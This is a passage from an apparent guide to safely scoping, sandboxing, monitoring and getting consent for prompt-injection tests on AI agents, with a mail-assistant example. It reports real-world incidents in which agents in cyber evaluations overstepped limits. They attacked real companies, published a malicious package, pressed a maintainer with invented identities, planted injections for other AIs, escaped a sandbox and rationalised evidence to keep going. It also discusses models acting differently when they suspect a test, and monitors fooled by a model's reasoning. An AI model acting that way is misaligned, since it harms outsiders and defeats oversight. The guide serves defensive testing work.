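Copied sites also need more containment, because they run on full web servers, the agent uses a browser, and a copied page may link to the live site. If the network is open, an agent that follows such a link could post the payload in public. In one of the 2026 incidents, a fictional target had the same name as a real website. Testers can avoid this by using names that end in .test, which internet standards reserve for testing. Copied sites take longer to reset too, because each site's database must be restored.

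Only tests on a live product include the operator's actual model, filters and approval screens, but a tester working through her own accounts also controls the fewest layers. Szczepaniak and colleagues, for example, controlled their test accounts but not the companies' servers. A tester in that position cannot restore the product from a clean copy or see everything the model read, and she may be unable to stop an action once it begins. She therefore relies mainly on the harmless payload and invented data for protection.

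It makes sense to use the settings in order of increasing risk. A tester can run thousands of simulations to find which payloads and carriers matter, then use a copy of the product to check whether the successful ones work through a real interface, and finally make a few dozen attempts on the live product to see whether its safeguards change the result. Some injections that fail in simulation might work on the real product, so the tester should also try a few of those in the later settings.

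### Does isolation hide the behaviour?

Isolation may suppress the behaviour that the tester wants to measure, sometimes simply because connections fail. If the network block stops a message that the agent tried to forward, she may conclude that the agent resisted when it had followed the attacker's instructions. A payload with several steps may also stop at the first failed connection, so she never sees the rest. A receiver inside the sandbox, like the one Wu and colleagues used, solves both problems.

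Strong isolation can also make an agent fail at the user's task for reasons unrelated to the injection. In some of Hawk's hardened sandboxes, a browser will not start with its usual settings. METR notes that in certain network configurations, looking up almost any website name returns a stand-in address, whether or not the site exists. Control runs, which use the same tasks and a carrier without the payload, can reveal such failures.

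Control runs also expose faults in the success measure. In one group of 15 tasks, Wu and colleagues recorded DeepSeek-V4-Pro copying the pattern of the planted tools on 10, and still on 9 when the malicious parts were removed. Without the control, the attack would have seemed far more effective on those tasks than it was.

The model's beliefs about its situation are harder to control. AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox with no outside access except to language models and asked it to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute, whose name appeared in network settings and security certificates, and inferred the operator's full name. An agent that can name a testing institute may well conclude that someone is testing it. A sandbox that reveals the tester's name also contains real personal information that could leak. The tester should give machines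 and accounts neutral names.

If a model suspects that it is being tested, the results could shift in either direction. The model may behave more carefully than it would for a real user, or it may forward a bank statement more readily because it thinks the bank is fake. Anthropic's preliminary account of its incidents suggests that the less careful response does occur. The models were initially told that their environment was simulated, and they may have explained away later evidence that they had reached the real internet.

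Simulation can still reveal some misbehaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating, then tested it with simulated tools. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less. The simulation could distinguish a reckless model from more careful ones, but as the real incidents show, a good result in simulation does not guarantee good behaviour outside it. The experiment also concerned cheating, so it is only indirect evidence about injected instructions.

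A tester can look for the gap by giving the same canary message to the sandboxed assistant and to the live one in her spare account. She needs about 200 runs in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 20%. If she can do only 30 in each, she should report both rates with their margins of error and avoid claiming that they agree. Opening the sandbox's network would be a poor way to make the test more realistic, because it would expose outsiders without giving the copied assistant the live product's filters.

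### A sandbox for the mail assistant

The table specifies a sandbox for testing whether a message can make the assistant forward an invented bank statement. The tester runs her own copy of the assistant, with a mail server and a calendar that nobody else uses. The numerical limits are examples that she should adjust to the length of an ordinary task.

| Part | Setting | Check before the first run |
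|---|---|---|
| Machine | A container on a spare computer or in a virtual machine, with current security updates and limits on processor and memory use | Confirm that nothing else of value runs on the machine |
| Files | No folders shared with the tester's computer; copies of the invented mail inside the sandbox | Search the container for real documents and the tester's name |
| Network | An internal network joining the tools, mail server and calendar, with no route to the internet | From each container, try to open a page on a server the tester owns; the server should record no visit |
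| Model access | A program outside the sandbox calls the model's API; the provider's own search, browsing and code tools stay off | Send one harmless request and confirm that a request for a web search fails |
| Credentials | Inside, passwords that work only on the copied servers; outside, one API key with a spending cap | Search the container's files and environment variables for the key |
| Tools | Reading and sending mail, and reading and editing the calendar | Confirm that the configuration offers no other tool |
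| Mail server | Stores every outgoing message, whatever its address, and delivers nothing outside | Send a message to an unfamiliar address and find it in the store |
| Names | Neutral machine names and mail addresses ending in .test | Look for the tester's employer in settings and certificates |
| Data | A statement from an invented bank containing TEST-9052, and a payload asking for the subject line TEST-9053 | Confirm that each canary appears only where the tester put it |
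| Reset | A clean copy of the mail, calendar, assistant memory and container for every run, and a new conversation | Leave a marker in each place, reset, and confirm that all the markers have gone |
| Logs | Everything the model reads and writes, every tool call and result, blocked connections and software versions, stored where no assistant reads them | Put a marker at the start of a very long message and find it in the log |
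| Automatic limits | 20 tool calls, five minutes and a fixed sum of money per run | Set the limit to one call and confirm that the run ends |
| Manual halt | One command, outside the sandbox, that stops calls to the model and shuts down the container | Use it during a rehearsal |
| Control runs | The same user requests, with an ordinary message in place of the carrier | Confirm that the assistant completes the task and no canary appears |

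## Setting the scope of a test and stopping when it is exceeded

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but someone still has to decide what the test may do. The scope of a test records that decision as a written list of the systems and data the test may touch and the actions it may take. Anything not listed is off limits. The tester should write the scope before the first run, because a surprising result might later tempt her to look further.

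### Reach, permission and instructions

What an agent can reach depends on its network connections, tools and passwords. What it is permitted to touch depends on the scope of the test, and ultimately on the people who own the systems. Its instructions are whatever the tester, the developer or the user has written in its prompt. It is easy to overlook that these can differ. An agent may be able to reach systems it has no permission to touch, and its prompt may leave out limits that are written in the scope.

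The scope, the assistant's access and its instructions can set different limits even in a simple test. Suppose the tester has finished with her sandbox and connects the commercial mail assistant to her spare mailbox. The assistant can write to any address, but the scope permits it to write only to her second mailbox. Its instructions mention no addresses, because an ordinary user's would not. If an injection makes the assistant write to a stranger, the message exceeds the scope, but neither the network nor the prompt prevents it.

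Where she can, the tester should limit what the agent can do to what the permission covers, for example by switching off tools the test does not need. Instructing the agent to stay within scope is a weaker substitute, especially in a prompt injection test, because an injection works by overriding the agent's existing instructions.

### A scope statement for the mail assistant

A scope statement covers targets, actions, data, time, stop conditions and contacts. The statement below is for 30 attempts on the live product, using the invented bank statement and the canaries from earlier. Its limits are examples.

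| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Targets | The mail assistant, connected to one test mailbox and its calendar, and a second mailbox that receives the forwarded statement. The tester owns both mailboxes. Every other account, address and website is out of scope. |
| Actions | The tester may send carrier messages to the first mailbox and ask the assistant to summarise unread mail. The assistant may read that mail and forward messages to the second mailbox. It may not write to anyone else, invite guests, open links or change settings. |
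| Data | Invented messages only, including the statement that contains TEST-9052. The tester keeps the logs until the operator has dealt with any flaw she reports. |
| Time | 30 attempts of at most five minutes each, on two named weekdays between 9:00 and 17:00, with the tester watching. |
| Stop the attempt | The five minutes run out, or the assistant cannot open the mailbox or find the statement. |
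| Stop the whole test | The assistant writes to an unlisted address or uses an unlisted tool; a canary appears anywhere unexpected; a real person's data appears; the operator or the mail service objects. |
| Contacts | The tester; a colleague who can also disconnect the assistant; the operator's security address; the mail service's abuse desk. |

Each stop condition should be an event that a program or a tired person can recognise at once, such as "the assistant writes to an unlisted address" rather than "the assistant behaves unsafely".

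The scope statement also has to permit the action that the injection is meant to cause. Here the injection is an instruction to forward the invented statement to the second mailbox, so that action is in scope. If the tester had banned all forwarding, her stop rule would end every successful attempt before the canary arrived, and she would record too few successes.

To stop the whole test, she disconnects the assistant from the mailbox, saves the logs and tells her colleague. She does not resume until she knows the cause and has corrected the scope or the set-up.

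### Three ways to reach outsiders

In 2026, three organisations found that agents in their tests had acted against real outsiders. The tests were cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computers, not prompt injection tests. The agents were told to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, so they were far more likely to do damage than a mail assistant. The cases are still useful here because a successful injection also makes an agent do things its user never asked for.

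Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations. These six runs made up three incidents. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Anthropic had stated in the prompts that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular, led to a misconfiguration that gave the models access without either company knowing.

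In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared its name with the fictional target. The model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the last run, an unreleased research model broke into another organisation's systems and stopped once it recognised that the organisation was real.

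Nobody noticed the intrusions at the time. The earliest runs dated from April, but Anthropic began its review on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The two affected organisations it could reach had not detected the intrusions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) corrected the count. The first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found no other case as serious. It also revised its July explanation, which had described the incidents as mainly operational failures because the models said in their reasoning that the targets were simulated.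 Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. It also blamed two faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and accepted a risk of harm to finish the task.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its tests so that agents could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, it tested seven models in 122 runs, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also tried to plant prompt injections where other people's AI systems might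 read and obey them.

The institute gives several causes for the behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt made it appear impossible within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from real people. Staff had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough. General security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The institute notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted. The institute has found no evidence of resulting harm. It now requires a specific justification for internet access, and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable.

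According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment and then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

These failures need different fixes. A stronger sandbox would not have helped the institute, because its agents used a connection it had given them. Anthropic could have found its open connection by testing the network before the first run. Such a test does not reveal an unknown flaw in the sandbox itself, so testers of capable agents need several layers of isolation.

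### What a pilot can show

A pilot, meaning a small number of trial runs, can easily miss a rare problem, just as a short escape trial can. If p is the chance that a run goes out of scope, rearranging the formula for repeated attempts gives n, the number of independent runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Anthropic's original count of 6 in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 0.0000426 per run. At that rate, a test would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. A pilot of 100 runs would have had about a 0.4% chance, and a pilot of 1,000 about 4%.

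But the runs were not independent. Four of the six repeated the same exercise, with the same real company within reach. If those four count as one case, the rate is 3 in 141,006, and the required number doubles to about 141,000. Every known incident also occurred in exercises built by the same partner, so a pilot in another partner's exercises might have found no incidents however long it ran. A short pilot in the exercise whose target had the same name as a real company might have exposed the fault quickly.

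The institute's figures show how much the conditions matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. At that rate, 13 independent runs would have given a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But these runs were not independent either, because one run changed the conditions for later ones. UK AISI reports that one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents found and used them.

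If 300 independent pilot runs produce no violation, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, so a tester who plans 10,000 runs should prepare for up to a hundred violations. A pilot is therefore a poor way to find an open network, which the sandbox's network check tests for directly. Pilots are better for finding frequent problems, such as a task that confuses the agent or a stop rule that ends every attempt.

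### Instructions, not claims

Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to state in every prompt what is in and out of scope, including the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of network access. It also asks them to phrase each boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access", because the tester may be wrong about the environment.

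Falsely telling a model that it has no internet access does more harm than not mentioning access at all, because a model that then reaches a real website has reason to treat the site as part of the exercise. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if the connection is open by mistake.

Mythos 5's conduct in the package incident fits this explanation. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the run separately, without the earlier text. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the false sentence in the prompt, because the model had also been building on its own earlier conclusions for hundreds of steps.

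None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model proceeded much less often.

Anthropic tested the effect of an explicit boundary by replaying Mythos 5 from points close to its harmful actions and inserting a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came between the message and the decision, and in 40% when three turns did.

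*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's own technical follow-up, reports the other experiments. When a run grows too long for a model to read at once, a summary replaces the earlier text. The researchers edited this summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, then let the run continue with simulated tools. The model continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

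The results support Anthropic's rule, since one plain prohibition worked where 16 pieces of information had not. An exception is that a single unambiguous statement that a server was on the public internet also kept Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route in Anthropic's replays, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated route. A tester can write such a statement only if they know the network is open.

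These results also show that an instruction cannot be the only barrier. Three failures in 25 are compatible with a true failure rate between about 3% and 31%. Both teams intervened after an attack was under way, so a boundary that the model reads at the start may fail less often than these figures suggest. But during a long test, the first message is soon far back in the conversation, and a summary may leave the boundary out. A tester can reduce both problems by having the test software repeat the boundary at regular intervals and after every summary.

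Asking the agent whether it has understood is a weak check. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.

Scope instructions can also change the result of a prompt injection test. If the tester tells the mail assistant never to forward bank statements, she is no longer measuring how it treats an ordinary user's mail. She should therefore put a boundary in the agent's prompt only if it is unrelated to the payload, such as a ban on opening websites in a test about forwarding. The ban on writing to strangers overlaps with the payload, so she should leave it out of the prompt and enforce it with the mail server in the sandbox. On the live product, she has to watch the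 sent folder instead. She should use the same wording in control and attack runs, or she will not know whether the wording or the injection caused a difference.

### Do newer models keep to the scope?

The next model may still need a tester's help to respect boundaries. Both October follow-ups found that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they compared. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the institute's run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In the experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

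XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over what caused the improvement. Anthropic credits better training, while the institute suspects that newer models more often notice when they are being evaluated. As evidence, Anthropic reports that its recent models show less of the biased reasoning seen in the incidents, and that adding training environments designed to teach good conduct reduced such reasoning in a separate evaluation. It claims only that this may account for some of the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues read Opus 5.5's reasoning and found that it more often mentioned that its conduct might be being tested, a suspicion that generally leads models not to attack. They also call this a partial explanation.

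Both explanations could be true, since a model could have learned better habits and also become better at spotting a test. Replays in a simulation cannot easily separate the two, because a model that suspects a test there is correct. The institute's explanation is more worrying for anyone planning a test, since good behaviour that depends on noticing the test could disappear in a convincing environment or on a live product.

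A model can also become less careful when it suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's own simulation of the package incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions far less often than Mythos 5, and did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be informative.

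The improvement is not universal, either. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises a September evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) requires that the environment prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Whoever is right about the cause, a tester should keep the same network block and stop rules when she changes to a newer model.

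### Tasks that the agent can finish

An agent that cannot complete its task by permitted means may try others. Anthropic therefore asks partners to confirm before a run that each challenge is solvable in principle. Several of the incidents began when the intended route failed. Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its simulated target before it found the real company. The research model lost its target partway through its run because the machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a long run could continue after its target had shut down.

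The research model then spent a long time debating whether the internet it had found was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and attacked neighbouring systems. Anthropic replayed the run with one change. It told the model that if a fault made the task impossible, it could end the run without penalty by using a command and giving a valid reason. The model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. In replays from the later point where it had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time, so this option works best if the agent knows about it before it starts improvising.

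UK AISI notes that in some of its runs, agents acted out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Checking that a task is solvable therefore removes only one cause of out-of-scope behaviour.

In the mail test, the tester should check that both the user's request and the injected task can be completed within the scope. A control run confirms that the assistant can open the mailbox and summarise it. If the payload asks for a bank statement that the tester forgot to put in the mailbox, an assistant that obeys may search connected folders or ask somebody for a copy. Before the first attempt, she should open the invented statement and forward it to the second mailbox herself, then delete the forwarded copy so that she does not mistake it for a successful injection. The mailboxes should also stay open for longer than the longest attempt.

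### Watching a run and stopping it

Anthropic also asks for continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor, which may be a set of fixed rules or another model, has to check each run against the scope. If a run exceeds the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

The power to stop a test matters because damage can happen quickly. Mythos 5's package was public for about an hour before the library's security system removed it, and 15 systems ran it in that time. One of them leaked credentials that the model used to break into a security company's database. Even the institute's response, which took less than an hour from the alert, might have come too late for some of those systems. A monitor that blocks an action before it happens avoids this delay.

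A monitor's input affects what it catches. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth. It reports that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A different set, which reviews the model's reasoning after the run for signs of sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic built the monitors and tested them on incidents it already knew about, so the results are weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar case.

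Judging actions rather than explanations matters even more in a prompt injection test, because a language model that monitors the test by reading the whole transcript also reads the payload, which might influence its verdict. For the mail assistant, a short conventional program is enough, and injected text cannot influence it because it never interprets the text. The program compares the recipient with the one permitted address before each outgoing message, and the tool with the permitted list before each tool call. A mismatch blocks the action, ends the attempt and alerts the tester.

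She can install such a check in her own copy of the assistant, but usually not in the commercial product, because the mail may leave the operator's servers before she sees anything. When testing the commercial product, she watches the sent folder, the calendar and the second mailbox, runs one attempt at a time, and disconnects the assistant if anything unlisted appears. Disconnecting comes too late to stop the first unlisted action, so she leaves out any payload whose first step could do irreversible harm.

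## Whose consent a test needs

A test that stays within its written scope can still wrong someone if the tester wrote the scope without asking the people the test affects. Consent is their informed and voluntary agreement. People easily confuse it with authorisation, which is permission from someone entitled to grant access to a system, and with notification, which is telling people about a test without asking them. Consent also differs from legality. The table varies one example, the message that makes a mail assistant add a calendar entry, so that only one of the four is present each time.

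| The tester has | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A colleague lets her test the assistant he uses at work. His employer owns the mailbox, hears nothing of the test and operates in a country that forbids tests without the owner's permission. | The employer's authorisation, notice to the employer, legality |
| Authorisation | An employer allows tests on every staff mailbox, including private correspondence that local law bars it from opening. Nobody tells the staff. | The employees' consent, notice to them, legality |
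| Notification | She tells a stranger that a test message will arrive on Monday, then sends it without waiting for his answer. His country also forbids this. | The stranger's consent, the operator's authorisation, legality |
| Legality | She puts the instruction on her own website, in a country whose law allows it. A visitor's agent reads the page and adds the entry to his calendar. | The visitor's consent, authorisation from the agent's operator, notice to either |

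Consent and authorisation often have to come from different people. An employer can authorise a tester to use its mail system, but this does not mean the employee whose calendar the tester fills has agreed to take part. The employee can consent to his own involvement but may have no right to authorise access to the system.

### The Menlo principles and the parties to a test

In 1979 the Belmont Report set out three principles for medical and behavioural research in the United States: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapted them to research on computers and networks and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. It argued that studying a machine can harm people the researcher never meets, so researchers should begin by listing everyone their work could affect.

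Respect for persons means that people decide for themselves whether to take part. To consent, they must be told what will happen, understand it, and be free to refuse or withdraw. One person's consent does not cover the rest of a group, so a mailbox owner cannot consent for a colleague who receives an automatic invitation. Under *The Menlo Report*, the company that runs a network or platform may sometimes consent for users the researcher cannot ask individually.

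Beneficence means keeping the probable harm low and weighing any remaining harm against the benefit to society. The researcher's own publication does not count as a benefit. She should also plan for mishaps, for instance by keeping a list of people to warn.

Justice concerns who bears the burden of a test. Convenience is a poor reason to impose one on volunteer software projects, which are tempting because they accept text from strangers and work mostly in public. It is fair to choose people because they are willing and understand the risk, even if they are not typical users.

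Respect for law and public interest requires researchers to obey applicable laws and contracts, be open about their methods and answer for them. As a rough check, *Respect for Law and Public Interest*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, suggests that researchers ask whether they would be comfortable if their home-town newspaper described their procedures on its front page.

Applied to the parties in a prompt injection test, the principles lead to different requests:

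| Party | What the tester should have before she starts | What she owes them besides |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Terms of use that allow the test, or specific permission | A volume of attempts that does not disrupt the service |
| Application operator | Authorisation for any test on the live product | A report of what she finds |
| Account holder | His own consent, even if his employer has authorised the test | A clean mailbox and calendar afterwards |
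| Platform hosting the carrier | Permission from the platform and from the moderators or maintainers of the space | Removal of the carrier on an agreed date |
| Bystanders | Usually nothing, because she cannot know who they are | A design that does not reach them, and a prompt warning if it does |
| People hired or invited to attack | Their informed consent, with the right to stop | Support, and honesty about how she will use their work |

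The easiest way to respect these parties is to involve fewer of them. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) examines ways to make an agent's safety check approve one action while the agent's software performs another. The researchers listed the people their work could affect, including the agents' users and the software's maintainers, and weighed the Menlo principles for each. They ran every attack on their own accounts and machines, and queried commercial models through paid accounts within the providers' terms and rate limits. They also surveyed tools on other people's servers, but only read the servers' published descriptions, at a low rate, and ran none of their code.

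Szczepaniak and colleagues also applied the Menlo principles to their tests on nine live products, and concluded that the study involved no human subjects and required no review by an ethics board. Their use of test accounts and planted data supports this conclusion, but it would be doubtful for a test on a stranger's assistant. Under the US rules that *The Menlo Report* cites, a person becomes a human subject if a researcher obtains data about them by intervening in their life, which includes manipulating their surroundings for research. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues point out that those surroundings could include the person's computer. A tester who changes what a stranger's assistant does and records the result may therefore be studying the stranger, even if she thinks she is only testing software.

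### When researchers may deceive people or skip consent

*The Menlo Report* lists four conditions under which US rules allow an ethics board to waive or alter consent. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, roughly the level of risk in everyday life. The waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. The study must be impracticable without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researchers must give the subjects relevant information afterwards. The US government has since added a condition for studies that use identifiable records. Only the board can make this decision, however important a researcher thinks her work is.

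Studies that deceive people need the same scrutiny. Researchers may give people misleading information when they ask for consent, or observe them without their knowledge under a waiver. In either case, the board may require the researchers to explain what they did in a debriefing and to let people have their data destroyed.

In phishing studies, where researchers send deceptive emails to learn who falls for them, a researcher may ask for an exception even to the debriefing, on the ground that learning of the deception would upset people more than a real phishing email would. *The Menlo Report* leaves the board to weigh this claim against the value of the study. The board should be wary, because skipping the debriefing also spares the researcher complaints.

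The case for waiving consent is much weaker for most prompt injection tests than for phishing studies. People who know that a fake email is coming read their mail differently, so asking for their consent first spoils the measurement. A user's consent does not change how a mail assistant behaves, provided the agreement is kept out of anything the assistant reads. The tester can therefore ask the account holder openly and still measure the same behaviour.

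Tests of the user are an exception, because a precise warning would affect whether people notice a false appointment or approve a suspicious action without reading it. The tester can instead ask volunteers to agree to an unannounced test at some point during the next month, then debrief them. The same issue arises in exercises inside a company, such as the one in which an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The company can authorise the use of its systems, but that is separate from the colleague's agreement to such exercises.

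Approval from an ethics board has limits. *The Menlo Report* warns that boards often lack technical expertise and may exempt a study without seeing its risk. Even if a board waives consent, the law may still require it from the system's owner or the people whose messages the system holds.

### The Linux patches

In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers sent Linux developers deliberately flawed patches (proposed code changes), as Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* reports. The researchers wanted to find out whether someone could slip a security flaw into open-source software by disguising it as a useful fix. They sent five patches from two accounts under false names, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, did not know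 they were taking part in a study.

The researchers published their paper in February 2021. In April, patches from a separate project at the university angered the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who took them for another round of the experiment. He asked developers to stop accepting the university's patches and to review all its earlier contributions. The technical advisory board of the Linux Foundation, which supports Linux development, soon found that the recent patches appeared to be in good faith. A full review then found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

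The Linux Foundation asked the researchers to disclose every flawed patch and withdraw the paper, which they did. The university apologised for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the advisory board recommended that the university review its patches internally before sending them and that the board and researchers write a guide to good practice.

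The study caused harm even though no Linux user received a flawed patch. Maintainers spent time on code that the researchers knew was bad, and then on checking years of honest work. The ban also affected people at the university who had nothing to do with the study. A post on the discussion site MetaFilter, *How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021), states that the researchers and their ethics board had apparently decided that the study was not research on humans. If so, they overlooked the maintainers, whose decisions the study measured.

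A tester who plants an injection in a pull request, which is a patch submitted through a site such as GitHub, takes up the time of a maintainer, who has to read it. The coding agents of everyone who works on the project may read it too. The maintainer loses this time even if the injection is only a harmless canary. The AI Security Institute's agents also took up maintainers' time in 2026, when they contacted real maintainers. The tester should first ask permission from someone who can speak for the project, agree on a way to withdraw the pull request before anyone merges it, and submit it under her own name. If the reviewers must not know about the test, a project leader who does not review the request can give permission and stop the test if necessary. It is simpler still to copy the repository and test agents on the copy.

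### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-written comments to try to change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts (Willison, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. None of the comments disclosed that a model had written them, although the forum's rules require this.

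The moderators described the design in their announcement, *META* (2025), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. A second model inferred each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their earlier posts, and the model that wrote the comments used this profile to tailor its argument. In some comments it posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The researchers read every comment to make sure it was harmless, and argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

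The university's ethics commission had approved a plan to use arguments based on values. According to the moderators, the researchers switched to personalised arguments without going back to the commission. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the commission had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding.

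The moderators learned of the study when the researchers wrote to them after it had ended. They replied that they would have refused permission. They also filed a complaint, and they told the forum's members in April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first defended publication because it considered the risks minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish and stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports. Reddit banned the accounts, and the commission promised stricter review, including coordination with communities before such experiments.

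The researchers' main reason for secrecy addresses only one of the four conditions for a waiver, that the study be impracticable without one. The moderators had a partial answer to it, since OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum. But a copy cannot show whether a person would change his mind in a live conversation, so the two studies did not address quite the same question. The researchers' study had more trouble meeting the other conditions. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), rejected the idea that deceiving a community in this way was low risk. The profiles also used people's posts for a purpose they had never agreed to. The fact that a post is public does not settle whether a researcher may use it, since *The Menlo Report*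 warns that ethics boards may not treat identifiable data as exempt from review just because anyone can see it.

The r/ChangeMyView case suggests that moderators are the natural people to ask for consent to a prompt injection test on a forum. They know what their members would tolerate, and they can keep the test secret, whereas a public notice would reveal it. They may also agree, since the moderators of r/ChangeMyView told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. If they refuse, the tester can use a private copy of a forum, as WASP does. A new payload or a new way of choosing targets needs fresh approval, because the moderators and the ethics board agreed only to the old one.

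Neither precedent rules out field experiments. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Reddit study unethical but defend transparent experiments.

### Does reading a public page amount to consent?

The Linux and Reddit studies deceived people directly. A tester who puts an injection on a web page may feel that she deceives nobody, because only software will act on it. She might argue that anyone whose agent reads a public page has accepted the risk. The argument needs four premises:

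- Anyone may publish text on a public page, including text that an agent could mistake for an instruction.
- People who let agents read public pages know that such text exists and that agents sometimes obey it.
- Whoever knowingly takes a risk accepts the harm that results.
- Accepting the risk from strangers in general includes accepting it from a tester.

The freedom to publish deserves respect. Nobody expects a writer to ask every reader's permission before quoting an injection in order to explain it, even though the quotation might set off a careless agent. A tester is in a different position because she chooses her payload to make agents follow it. The freedom to publish is also limited on a forum or in someone else's repository, where other people set the rules.

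Most users probably do not know what their agents are exposed to. An operator can switch on web access by default, and many people who use an assistant have never heard of prompt injection. They have had no notice of the risk, so by the standard of *The Menlo Report* they have not consented to it. Some of the people who could be harmed, such as those whose messages are in the mailbox, did not choose to use the agent.

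A user can know about a risk, even fully, without consenting to it. A woman who leaves her bicycle unlocked knows that a thief may take it, but she has not given him permission. Consent to one use also does not extend to another. A user may accept that his agent will encounter advertising, errors and the occasional criminal without agreeing to take part in a study.

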